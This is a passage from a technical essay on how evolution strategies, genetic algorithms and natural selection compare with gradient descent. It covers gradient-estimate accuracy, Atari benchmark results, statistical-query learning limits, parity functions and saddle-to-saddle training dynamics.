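The squared length of the estimate is therefore 1 + 2/N + (n − 1)/N on average, which equals (N + n + 1)/N. The part that points along the gradient has an average length of 1. Dividing this by the typical total length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

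cosine ≈ √(N / (N + n + 1))

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. With two weights and four perturbations, the cosine is about 0.76. With 30 perturbations and a billion parameters, it is about 0.00017, or 1 in 5,800, so on this even slope a step lowers the loss 1/5,800 as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Raising the cosine to ½ would take about 330 million perturbations.

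Researchers have fine-tuned language models with ES, even though the above seems to rule it out for large networks. Part of the explanation may be that n overstates the difficulty. Salimans and colleagues give the example of duplicating every input to a linear model, which doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. ES makes the same progress if the noise and the learning rate are reduced. Most of the estimate still points in directions that don't affect the loss, but moving in them does no harm.

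### Where exact gradients are not available

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and receives rewards, such as points in a video game. Backpropagation can't compute how the score depends on the weights, because it can't run through the rules of the game. Policy gradient methods instead choose actions partly at random and make those that came before high rewards more likely. It is hard to tell which of many actions earned the reward, so the variance of this gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies (ES) avoid this source of noise because they perturb the weights once and play a whole game with them.

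Salimans and colleagues tested ES on 51 Atari games, using the screen pixels as input. It scored higher than A3C, a policy gradient method, in 23 games and lower in 28. ES used about three times as many game frames as A3C but a similar amount of computation. It was also much easier to spread over many machines, because each machine could regenerate the others' random perturbations from shared seeds. The machines therefore only had to exchange scores, rather than gradients with millions of entries. ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18.

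ES needed more experience than TRPO, another policy gradient method, on some control tasks. It took nearly eight times as many simulated time steps to match TRPO on a walking task, but only about a third as many on a swimming task. Its success in games doesn't contradict the cosine formula, because the policy gradient it was compared with was also a noisy estimate.

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, went further and used no gradient estimate. Their genetic algorithm mutated all of a network's more than four million weights, selected the best of about 1,000 networks as parents and also kept an unchanged copy of the best one. They compared it on 13 Atari games with ES, A3C and DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. They also tried random search, which draws networks afresh and keeps the best. The following scores are from five of the games:

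| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm | ES | A3C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 370 | 191 | 797 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 760 | 23 | 163 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 1,440 | 22,140 | 4,359 |
| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 95 | −82 | 729 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 76,273 | 1,267,410 | 911,091 | 279,987 |

The genetic algorithm, ES and DQN each came first in three of the 13 games, and A3C in four. The comparison isn't quite fair, since DQN trained on a fifth as many frames and A3C was tested from different starting positions. Surprisingly, random search beat DQN in three games, ES in three and A3C in six. In Frostbite, one random network built an igloo block by block while avoiding enemies, then went inside to collect the reward.

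Such and colleagues concluded that some of these games are easier than researchers had thought, and that good networks are surprisingly common near the usual random starting weights. The genetic algorithm beat random search in every game, so selection helped. But where random search does well, success in four million dimensions reflects the ease of the task more than the strength of the search method. On the harder humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and ended with a slightly worse result.

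Search without gradients can also get stuck in local optima. In a maze where moving closer to the goal leads into a dead end, the genetic algorithm, ES, DQN and a relative of A3C all got stuck. The genetic algorithm reached the goal only when Such and colleagues ignored the reward and selected networks for visiting new places.

### How closely ES follows the gradient

In image classification the true gradient is available, so researchers can compare it directly with the gradient estimate from an evolution strategy (ES). Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters on MNIST digits. At each step they computed the ES estimate and the exact gradient on the same batch. Both methods used Adam to update the weights.

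With 10,000 offspring per step, the correlation between the estimate and the gradient was only 3.9%. ES still reached 96.99% accuracy on test images after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% using exact gradients. Reaching a correlation of 20% required about 274,000 offspring.

The cosine formula gives both of these correlations if the offspring come in mirrored pairs, as in Salimans and colleagues' work. A mirrored pair adds a perturbation to the weights in one offspring and subtracts it in the other, so 10,000 offspring test only 5,000 directions. For independent offspring, the formula would give 5.5% and 28%. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which kind they used, so the exact agreement is suggestive but not a proper test of the formula.

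Such weak estimates are enough because their errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while their small components along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for 2,000 steps, with 5,000 new directions sampled at each step, the total movement would be as accurate as a single estimate from 10 million directions, and its cosine with the gradient would be 0.87. A real gradient changes as the weights move, so the actual cosine is lower, but the errors still partly cancel.

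Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with the exact gradient plus random noise, adding enough noise that its correlation with the exact gradient fell to the level of the ES estimate. The learning curve was almost identical to the ES curve, even in its small fluctuations. In this experiment, ES with small perturbations behaved like gradient descent with a lot of added noise. They also used noisy gradients in place of ES to predict that a correlation of 20% would give 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 steps, close to the 99.11% they got with exact gradients.

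If an exact gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations, achieving this near-equality with 274,000 offspring takes about 90,000 times as much per step. Zhang and colleagues accept that ES makes no sense for ordinary image classification, but they see a use for it in reinforcement learning, where exact gradients aren't available and many processors can evaluate offspring at the same time.

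### Why ES prefers robust solutions

Zhang and colleagues used very small perturbations. With larger ones, ES no longer approximates gradient descent on the original loss, because it optimizes the average score of a cloud of parameter settings. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* with a hill whose top has been replaced by a hole where the score is zero. Gradient ascent stops at the edge of the hole. ES with a wide cloud moves the cloud's centre to the middle of the hole, the worst point in the area, because most of the settings in the cloud then land on the high ring around it.

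The two-weight network shows how this becomes an inductive bias. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, so gradient descent has no reason to move from one to another. Now add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to both weights. The average loss at a point on the curve becomes:

average loss = ½σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + ½σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.010 at (1, 1) and 0.021 at (2, 0.5). The loss rises more steeply on either side of the curve at (2, 0.5), so the same noise raises the average loss more there. If both gradient descent and ES start at (2, 0.5), gradient descent does not move, while ES tends to drift towards (1, 1). More generally, the cloud adds a penalty of about ½σ² times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Among solutions with equal loss, ES therefore tends to move towards those where the surrounding loss is flatter.

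Lehman and colleagues looked for this preference in networks that control the simulated humanoid, each with about 167,000 weights. They took ten networks from each of three methods (ES, the genetic algorithm and TRPO), choosing networks with similar walking scores. They then added random noise to the weights, at the same strength ES had used in training. The ES networks kept much more of their performance than the others.

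ES had trained with this noise, which was nearly ten times larger than the genetic algorithm's mutations. But the genetic algorithm's networks were less robust than the ES networks even when the noise was as small as those mutations. A genetic algorithm scores each network only at its exact weights, so a network can be selected even if most of its mutants would fail. The TRPO networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO adds no noise to the weights. Random variation during training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

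Robustness to changed weights is different from good performance on new inputs. In the two-weight network, all the solutions on the curve compute the same function, so moving to a flatter one doesn't change any predictions. In the model a·x₁ + b·x₂ with its single training example, all the solutions are equally flat, so a preference for flatness doesn't favor any of them, even though they make different predictions. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether robust networks also withstand other kinds of disturbance better.

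### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

ES averages its offspring to estimate the gradient. Simple mutation and selection also climb the gradient, without this averaging, if the mutations are small enough. Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks in 2021, and others have since extended it to more models of selection.

A simple case shows why it holds. A parent with parameters θ competes with one mutant, θ + m. The mutation m is equally likely to point in any direction, and each of its entries has variance s². The mutant's chance of winning is ½ if the two scores are equal and rises smoothly with its advantage. For a small advantage Δ, the chance is about ½ + cΔ, where c is the strength of selection. For a small mutation, Δ is about g·m, which is the sum of each slope of the score times the change in that parameter. The average movement in one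 generation is therefore:

average of m × (½ + c(g·m)) = c·s²·g

The ½ drops out because opposite mutations cancel. The remaining movement points exactly along the gradient g, and c·s² acts as the learning rate.

This is true only on average. If selection keeps every mutant that is better and rejects every one that is worse, a successful mutant in a network with a million parameters typically has a cosine of only 0.0008 with the gradient, so almost all of its movement is random.

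The result also doesn't show that the methods end up with the same solutions. In a small enough neighbourhood, any smooth landscape is approximately an even slope, and the gradient is the only direction that stands out. A search method that treats all directions alike can therefore only drift along the gradient there, so even very different methods will agree locally.

One difference is step size. In the formula above, steps shrink as the slope gets gentler, as they do in SGD. But if selection keeps every better mutant, the average step is about 0.4·s however gentle the slope is. This difference matters little if the question is only whether both methods go uphill, since Adam also rescales its steps and still counts as a gradient method. It matters more if the question is which solution they reach, because Adam and plain SGD can end up at solutions with different properties.

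The two methods differ more in their noise. When the two-weight network is at (1, 1) and trains on one noisy example at a time, each SGD step moves both weights up or both down. Mutations change the two weights independently, so they also move the network along the curve of solutions, which the batch noise at that point doesn't do. Mutations also move it off the saddle at (0, 0), where SGD stays stuck. Evolution can have correlated noise too, for instance if each generation lives in a randomly chosen environment that favours certain combinations of traits, but mutation still adds independent noise.

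In a population without mating, lines that carry different useful mutations compete, and most of those mutations are lost. Mating can combine these mutations, and if their effects simply add up, the population again follows the gradient on average. For the comparison with gradient descent to hold, the score must also stay fixed, as it does in image classification, where the training data don't change. But an animal's fitness depends on rivals and predators that are also evolving, so natural selection is often more like training a game-playing program against changing copies of itself.

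With large mutations, the equivalence no longer holds, which can be an advantage for evolution. Lehman and colleagues built a landscape in which a strip of zero score separates a slope from higher ground. Plain gradient ascent stopped at the strip because the gradient there is zero. ES with widely spread mutations produced some offspring on the far side, and it moved across because they scored highly. When there was no higher ground beyond the strip, ES stayed where it was. Gradient ascent with enough momentum also crossed the strip, but it did so whether or not there was higher ground beyond.

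## What evolution and gradient descent can learn in principle, 1993 to 2021

Experiments with particular games and networks cannot show that a method is unable to learn something, because a better network or a longer run might have succeeded. Theorists have therefore asked which functions a method can learn with a realistic amount of data and computation, given the best possible network. For both evolution and gradient descent, the answer depends on how much information the method gets about individual training examples.

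"Realistic" here means polynomial. If the inputs have n bits, the number of examples and steps may grow like n² or n¹⁰, but not like 2ⁿ. By this coarse standard, even the large reduction in computation from backpropagation makes no difference.

### Learning from averages

In 1993 the computer scientist Michael Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, set out to describe learners that can cope with wrong labels. His learner may not look at single examples. It can only ask for averages over the data, and it gets approximate answers. Let c be the target function, which gives each input x a label of +1 or −1. A statistical query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and a label, with values of +1 or −1, and a tolerance τ. The answer is some number v with:

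|v − average of q(x, c(x))| ≤ τ

Any v in this range is a valid answer, including the one least helpful to the learner. An efficient learner must succeed with polynomially many queries, and 1/τ must also be polynomial. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, explains the condition on 1/τ. Someone with real examples can answer a query by averaging over roughly 1/τ² of them, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, while an exponentially small tolerance would take exponentially many.

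A correlational query is narrower. The learner picks a function h(x) with values of +1 or −1 and asks only how well it matches the labels:

|v − average of h(x)·c(x)| ≤ τ

This average is 1 if h always matches the label, 0 if it matches half the time and −1 if it never does. Such learners tolerate random label noise because it scales every correlation by the same factor. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, each correlation shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its true value, and dividing by 0.6 restores it.

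Since every label is +1 or −1, any statistical query splits into two parts:

average of q(x, c(x)) = ½ · average of [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½ · average of [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]·c(x)

The first part doesn't involve the labels, and the second is a correlation. A learner that knows how the inputs are distributed can work out the first part, so correlational queries are then as powerful as statistical ones. According to Reyzin, correlational queries are weaker if the learner has to succeed for every distribution of inputs. The learner can then still learn half-spaces, which are functions that divide the inputs by a flat boundary, with statistical queries but not with correlational ones.

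The gradient fits this scheme. If a network outputs f(x) and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², the slope for a parameter w is:

average of f(x)·∂f/∂w − average of y·∂f/∂w

The labels appear only in the second term, the correlation between the labels and ∂f/∂w, which is the effect of the parameter w on the output. Measuring the full gradient therefore amounts to one correlational query per parameter, except that ∂f/∂w can take any value, not just +1 or −1.

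### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, modelled evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism meets conditions described by n on-or-off inputs, such as which proteins a cell is producing. For each condition x there is a best response f(x), either +1 or −1, and the organism's genome r produces a response r(x). The performance of the genome is the average of f(x)·r(x), so it is again a correlation. The model has four further ingredients:

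- **Representation:** a set of functions that genomes can encode, each computable in polynomial time.
- **Mutation:** a polynomial number of variants of each genome, none of them exceedingly rare.
- **Selection:** a test of every variant on a polynomial number of random conditions. A variant is beneficial if it beats its parent by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if it comes within t of the parent. If there are beneficial variants, one of them replaces the parent. Otherwise a neutral one does, or the parent stays.
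- **Tolerance:** a value of t that is not exponentially small, because a population of realistic size could not detect such tiny advantages.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance in a polynomial number of generations, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting genome. Selection depends only on total performance, not on which conditions the organism got wrong.

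Suppose the best response is +1 only when inputs 1 and 4 are both on, and all combinations of inputs are equally common. A genome is a list of inputs that must all be on before the organism responds with +1, and a mutation adds, removes or swaps one input. The empty list always gives +1, which is right a quarter of the time, so its performance is −0.5. The list {2} has performance 0 because requiring input 2, though it is irrelevant, makes the organism respond with +1 only half the time. Adding input 1 gives {1, 2}, with performance 0.5, and swapping input 2 for input 4 then gives {1, 4}, with performance 1.

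Valiant proved that a path of this kind exists for every such list when all combinations of inputs are equally common. Very long lists cause no difficulty because their inputs are almost never all on together, so a moderately long list gives nearly the same responses. The evidence for the model is mostly mathematical. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the model with a genetic algorithm in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, and they describe it as largely untested by experiment.

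### Why evolution matches correlational queries

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in this model can learn exactly what a learner using correlational queries can learn, as Kanade (2011) recounts in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. The learner can match evolution because a variant's performance is its correlation with the ideal function. To imitate a generation of evolution, the learner makes one correlational query for each variant and then applies the selection rule.

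For the other direction, evolution has to imitate a learner that makes queries. We can break the learner's queries into yes-or-no questions of the form "does the function φ have a correlation of at least θ with the target?", since several values of θ together pin down the correlation. The genome stores the answers so far, and the organism responds at random to part of its conditions. For each question there are two mutations:

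- The "yes" mutation records a yes and uses φ in place of a small share α of the random responses. This changes performance by α times the correlation of φ with the target.
- The "no" mutation records a no and leaves the responses as they were.

With a tolerance of αθ, the "yes" mutation is beneficial only if the correlation is at least θ, and it then replaces the parent. Otherwise the "yes" mutation is neutral at best, and if "no" mutations are far more common, one of them almost always replaces the parent instead. After the last question, the genome contains all the answers the learner would have received, and a final mutation switches the organism to the function the learner would have chosen.

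No one would expect to find such an organism in nature, because it amounts to a computer program that uses natural selection to write to its memory. Starting it from an arbitrary genome can also reduce its existing performance. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, removed this second weakness by proving that whatever can evolve in the model can do so without ever falling much below its initial performance, and can also keep up with an ideal function that changes slowly.

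Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, gives a construction that looks more like gradual improvement. Organisms may now respond with any number between −1 and 1, and their performance depends on the average squared error. Let ψ be the current function, which is still far from the target f. Run a successful query learner, but answer its queries as if ψ were the target. If every answer were also valid for f, the learner would end up close to f using only information about ψ. So if the learner ends up elsewhere, at least one query has noticeably different answers for ψ and f. By the splitting formula, the answers can differ only in the correlation part, which means that the query supplies a function g, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with f − ψ is at least some γ. Adding γg to ψ then reduces the error:

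average of (f − ψ − γg)² ≤ average of (f − ψ)² − 2γ² + γ² = average of (f − ψ)² − γ²

The learner's queries thus provide a small set of mutations that always includes an improvement, until the organism is close to the target. The squared error starts at no more than 4, so the organism gets there in at most 4/γ² steps. Feldman compares the process to a form of gradient descent that moves any response outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest limit. When the distribution of inputs is fixed, evolution scored this way can learn everything that can be learned from statistical queries, and its performance never has to fall.

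### Parity functions

The standard example of what queries cannot learn is a parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in a chosen set of input bits is odd or even. If we write −1 for a one and +1 for a zero, a parity is the product of its chosen bits. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose from n input bits, so there are 2ⁿ different parities.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated if all inputs are equally likely. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, because x₂² is always 1, and x₁x₃ is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. In general, the product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them. Flipping one of those bits reverses the product's sign, so its positive and negative values cancel and its average is zero.

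If genomes encode parities, the right one has performance 1 and every other has performance 0. The fitness landscape is then a single spike, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model, with 2ⁿ possible positions. More flexible genomes or networks don't help. The parities behave like perpendicular axes of length one, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared correlations of any function with values +1 or −1 with all 2ⁿ parities add up to 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of magnitude τ or more with that function, and for all the others the uninformative answer "0" is valid.

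There are 1.1 × 10¹⁵ parities on 50 bits, and a statistical query with a tolerance of 0.001 rules out at most a million of them. Finding the right one can therefore take about a billion queries, each of which needs an average over about a million examples. Kearns proved that no efficient learner can learn parities from statistical queries, and Valiant concluded that parities cannot evolve under any representation. He accepts that parities look biologically unnatural, and says his theory predicts this because organisms shouldn't contain mechanisms that depend on evolving arbitrary parities.

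Parities are easy, however, for a learner that can see single examples. Each example's label shows whether the number of ones among the chosen bits is odd or even, which gives a linear equation in 50 yes-or-no unknowns. About 52 random examples are enough on average, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination in a fraction of a second. But this method relies on every label being correct. Reyzin reports that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn parities in general when some of the labels are randomly wrong.

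### How little the gradient reveals about a parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied this reasoning directly to the gradient. With squared error, the target affects the slope for a parameter only through the correlation between the labels and ∂f/∂w. The squares of that function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of (∂f/∂w)², so for a randomly chosen parity the squared correlation is on average only 1/2ⁿ of this. Adding up over all the parameters gives their bound:

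average squared deviation of the gradient ≤ G²/2ⁿ

The deviation is the distance between the gradient for a random parity and the average gradient over all parities, and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The bound holds for any architecture and any parameter setting, and a version of it covers common classification losses.

For 50 bits and G = 1, the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. It applies to a squared distance, so the typical deviation is at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision arithmetic can round a number slightly above 1 by up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which can erase the difference between one parity and another. Double precision, with rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, would preserve it. But SGD estimates the gradient from random examples, and reducing the sampling noise to 2⁻²⁵ takes about 2⁵⁰ examples, as many as there are possible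 inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, which had ten times as many ReLUs as there were input bits. These networks can represent every parity, but training became harder as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. The slope is almost the same for every target, even if it is steep, so following it brings the network no closer to the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to this rather than to local minima or saddle points.

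The result concerns an unknown parity that may involve any of the bits. If the parity involves only three of 50 bits, there are 19,600 candidates, and the same bound allows a typical deviation of up to 1/140, which SGD can detect. Networks do learn such sparse parities. The difficulty also doesn't depend on the targets being perfectly uncorrelated, since *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) proves a similar bound for families of functions that are only almost pairwise independent.

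### What SGD gains from single examples

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that this bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't prove that SGD cannot learn parities. The gradient for a single example contains the factor f(x) − y, which reveals the label.

Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of examples, including parities, if someone chooses a suitable network and starting weights. They also proved that gradient descent on the average loss over all inputs cannot learn parities if each step adds a little random noise, even if the noise has a variance as small as 2^(−n/10) for inputs of n bits. For large n, a network of polynomial size trained this way for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps has an accuracy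 of at most ½ + 2^(−n/10), which is practically the same as guessing.

Practical training lies between these extremes. It uses batches of perhaps hundreds of examples and gradients of limited precision. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how batch size and precision interact. Let b be the batch size and ρ the rounding step for gradient entries between −1 and 1.

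| Precision and batch size | What SGD can learn with the best network and starting weights |
|---|---|
| ρ < 1/(8b) | Everything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| bρ² much larger than log n | No more than statistical queries can learn |
| In between | At least as much as statistical queries can learn, with the upper limit unknown |

For a batch of 100, the first condition requires ρ to be below 1/800, which takes only ten binary digits. With ρ = 0.001, a batch must contain well over a million examples before the second condition applies. Whatever the batch size, SGD can imitate any learner that uses statistical queries, as long as ρ is small compared with the tolerance.

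One step of SGD can answer a query, such as how common examples with label 0 and first bit 1 are. Let the labels be 0 or 1, let Φ(x) be the first bit of the input, and let the model be f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), with w starting at 0. The model at first predicts 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient. If two examples in a batch of four have label 0 and first bit 1, the gradient with respect to w is −2/4. A step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to 0.5, so the weight now stores the answer. The rest of the network can use it to choose the next query, whose answer the next step writes into another weight.

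A single example changes an average like this by 1/b. If the rounding steps are much smaller than 1/b, the network can compute exactly how many examples in the batch satisfy a condition. To isolate one example, it counts the examples that begin with a certain string of bits and lengthens the string over successive batches until only one example matches. Further averages over the same batch then give the remaining bits of that example. Repeating this procedure provides as many examples as any other learning algorithm would need.

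Abbe and colleagues proved the same for full-batch descent on m stored examples when ρ is below 1/(8m). For a million examples, that takes 23 binary digits. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing batches at random. Full-batch descent succeeds here because each example's contribution survives rounding, whereas it fails in Abbe and Sandon's theorem because noise hides that contribution.

In these theorems, SGD is more powerful than evolution only when it can recover single examples, so access to gradients isn't enough by itself. Large batches and coarsely rounded gradients limit SGD to statistical queries, which Feldman's organisms can match if their performance depends on squared error and the distribution of inputs is fixed. Evolution can't recover single examples under Valiant's selection rule, because the rule uses only total performance.

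### Why the universal networks are contrived

In the universality proofs, the starting weights already contain a learning algorithm. To learn parities, for example, SGD can copy examples into the weights, and the network then solves the resulting equations by Gaussian elimination. SGD only writes to memory, as natural selection does in the construction for correlational queries. Training must also leave the algorithm itself intact. Abbe and colleagues ensure this with a unit whose response has a flat section, the kind of region that Minsky saw as the main obstacle to hill-climbing. The slopes there are zero, so the weights don't change.

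Abbe and colleagues warn against taking their theorems as an explanation of why deep learning works, because their networks and starting weights look nothing like those used in practice. The theorems also don't provide one network that can learn everything learnable. Any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently is trivially learnable by an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs that function. A network that could learn everything learnable could therefore learn every such function, including those that cryptographers use because no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples.

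Networks usually start from random weights that treat all input bits alike. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to argue that a training method that fails on a randomly chosen parity also fails, from such a start, on any particular parity of typical size. They also prove that SGD using one example per step does little better than guessing at parities if its starting weights and steps contain enough noise, its learning rate is small and the network's derivatives stay within bounds. Roughly, this is because many small steps taken near the same point add up to an average over many examples, and for a parity that average contains almost no information about the target.

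Abbe and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Malach and others, who found that even a milder restriction on the starting weights, requiring the untrained network's output to be close to zero, can significantly change what gradient descent can learn.

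## What gradient descent learns first, 2013 to 2026

Gradient descent usually learns a task in parts, and the order affects which solution it reaches. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out this order exactly for linear networks with two layers of weights.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Suppose such a network has to learn the properties of a canary and a salmon. It has one input for each animal and six outputs. Four outputs stand for properties that both animals have (moving, breathing, eating and having skin), and the other two stand for flying and swimming. The target for each output is 1 if the animal has the property and 0 if not.

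A standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, splits this task into two independent patterns, each with a strength s:

- **What the animals share (s = 3).** A network that had learned only this pattern would output 1 for the four shared properties and ½ for both flying and swimming, whichever animal it was given.
- **How they differ (s = 1).** For the canary, this pattern adds ½ to flying and subtracts ½ from swimming. For the salmon it does the reverse.

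The square of a pattern's strength is the sum of the squares of the numbers it contributes. This is 2 × (4 + ¼ + ¼) = 9 for the shared pattern and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the difference. A pattern is therefore stronger if it involves more examples or more outputs.

Saxe and colleagues found starting weights from which each pattern behaves like a separate two-weight network. One weight, w₁, carries the pattern into the hidden layer and the other, w₂, carries it out. The pattern's share of the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)², which for s = 1 is the familiar loss of the two-weight network. With very small steps, the weights change according to:

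dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let a = w₁w₂ be the strength learned so far. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so both squares equal a, and the product rule gives:

da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so strong patterns grow faster. Growth slows as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, a pattern reaches half its full strength at time:

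t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

With a₀ = 0.001, this gives 1.33 for the shared pattern and 3.45 for the difference, or 133 and 345 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. At t = 2.1, the network has learned 99% of the shared pattern but only 6% of the difference, so its outputs for the two animals are nearly the same.

The order depends on having two layers. In a single layer with the same inputs, a is a weight and da/dt = s − a, so every pattern reaches half strength at t = 0.69. The second layer makes each weight's slope proportional to another weight, so a small early lead grows.

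The order also depends on small starting weights. If a₀ is a millionth, the two half-strength times move apart to 2.49 and 6.91. If a₀ is 0.5, the weaker pattern starts training already at half strength.

To test the formula, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. The formula closely matched linear networks with small random starting weights. It was also a reasonable approximation for a network with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, although Saxe and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the task. The same mechanism probably explains why the ordinary networks in Midler and Vazquez's experiment separated plants from animals before birds from fish.

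Evolution strategies and selection with small mutations should learn patterns in the same order as gradient descent, because on average they follow the gradient. But their random changes also push the weights of weak patterns away from zero. This has a similar effect to larger starting weights, so the order should be less distinct.

### From one saddle to the next

When a₀ is one millionth, the loss in the canary and salmon task falls from 5 to 0.50 by t = 3.3. It is still 0.45 at t = 5.4, and then drops almost to zero. On the plateau, the network has learned the shared pattern, but the two weights for the difference are still close to the saddle at (0, 0). A network with one hidden unit would never leave the plateau, because one linear unit can represent only one pattern.

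Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed that many other networks have saddles of this kind. In architectures where a unit with zero weights contributes nothing to the output, adding one to a small trained network whose slopes are all zero leaves all the slopes at zero. The best solution of a small network is therefore also a resting point for a larger one, usually a saddle.

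Paths between these saddles exist because units with equal weights also have equal slopes. They stay equal throughout training and act as a single unit. A wide network can thus leave one saddle with one more effective unit than before, improve until that unit is fully used, and slow down at the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues accordingly measure simplicity by the number of effective units, which means something different in each architecture:

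| Architecture | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Number of independent patterns (rank) |
| ReLU network | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image | Number of distinct filters |
| Attention layer, which combines information from different positions in a sequence | Number of heads, the units of such a layer |

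In linear networks, the stages of learning come from differences in strength between the patterns in the data. In a simplified attention layer, they come mainly from chance differences between the starting weights, because the gradient for each weight depends on a product of other weights. The equation dv/dt = v² roughly illustrates this growth. A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that starts at 0.009 is still at 0.083.

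Simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Adding hidden units to a linear network hardly changed the plateaus, but adding heads to the attention layer shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting weights were then closer together. Giving all patterns equal strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened them in the attention layer.

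Their analysis of the whole path covers only certain two-layer networks and doesn't apply to tanh networks in general. The stages are also less distinct when the starting weights are larger. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that along the fastest way out of the first saddle, the later layers carry close to a single pattern. They only conjecture that further saddles follow. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, call it an open problem to show that deeper networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training.

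The stages can also merge. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) found that deep networks with smooth units and a single output learn several features of the target together as they leave the first saddle. Rawal and DeWeese also calculated how long the first plateau lasts when r layers start with weights of size ε. The time grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and like 1/ε^(r − 2) for larger r. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the length of the plateau with two of these layers and makes it 100 times longer with four.

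### The order in nonlinear networks

Researchers have looked for a similar order in experiments on practical networks, without relying on this theory. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which check whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Of their four two-way classification tasks, one was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, two used CIFAR-10 photographs, and one used artificial data.

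They measured how many bits of information a network's predictions gave about the correct labels, and how many of those bits remained after accounting for the linear classifier's predictions. They counted the difference as explained by the linear classifier. When the networks had just become as good as that classifier, it explained 74% to 80% of the information.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy agree to some extent by chance, so Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the calculation with artificial classifiers that were equally accurate but made random errors. These explained only 2% to 52%, less than the linear classifier in every task. The networks later learned more than a linear classifier can, but kept what they shared with it even after fitting all the training examples.

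Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with smaller convolutional networks on a CIFAR-10 task where the best linear classifier reached only about 58% accuracy. The networks with two, four and six layers accounted for 68%, 72% and 72% of the 18-layer network's early performance, while artificial classifiers of equal accuracy accounted for 20%, 31% and 40%. The stages of learning overlapped more than in the linear comparison, and the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity.

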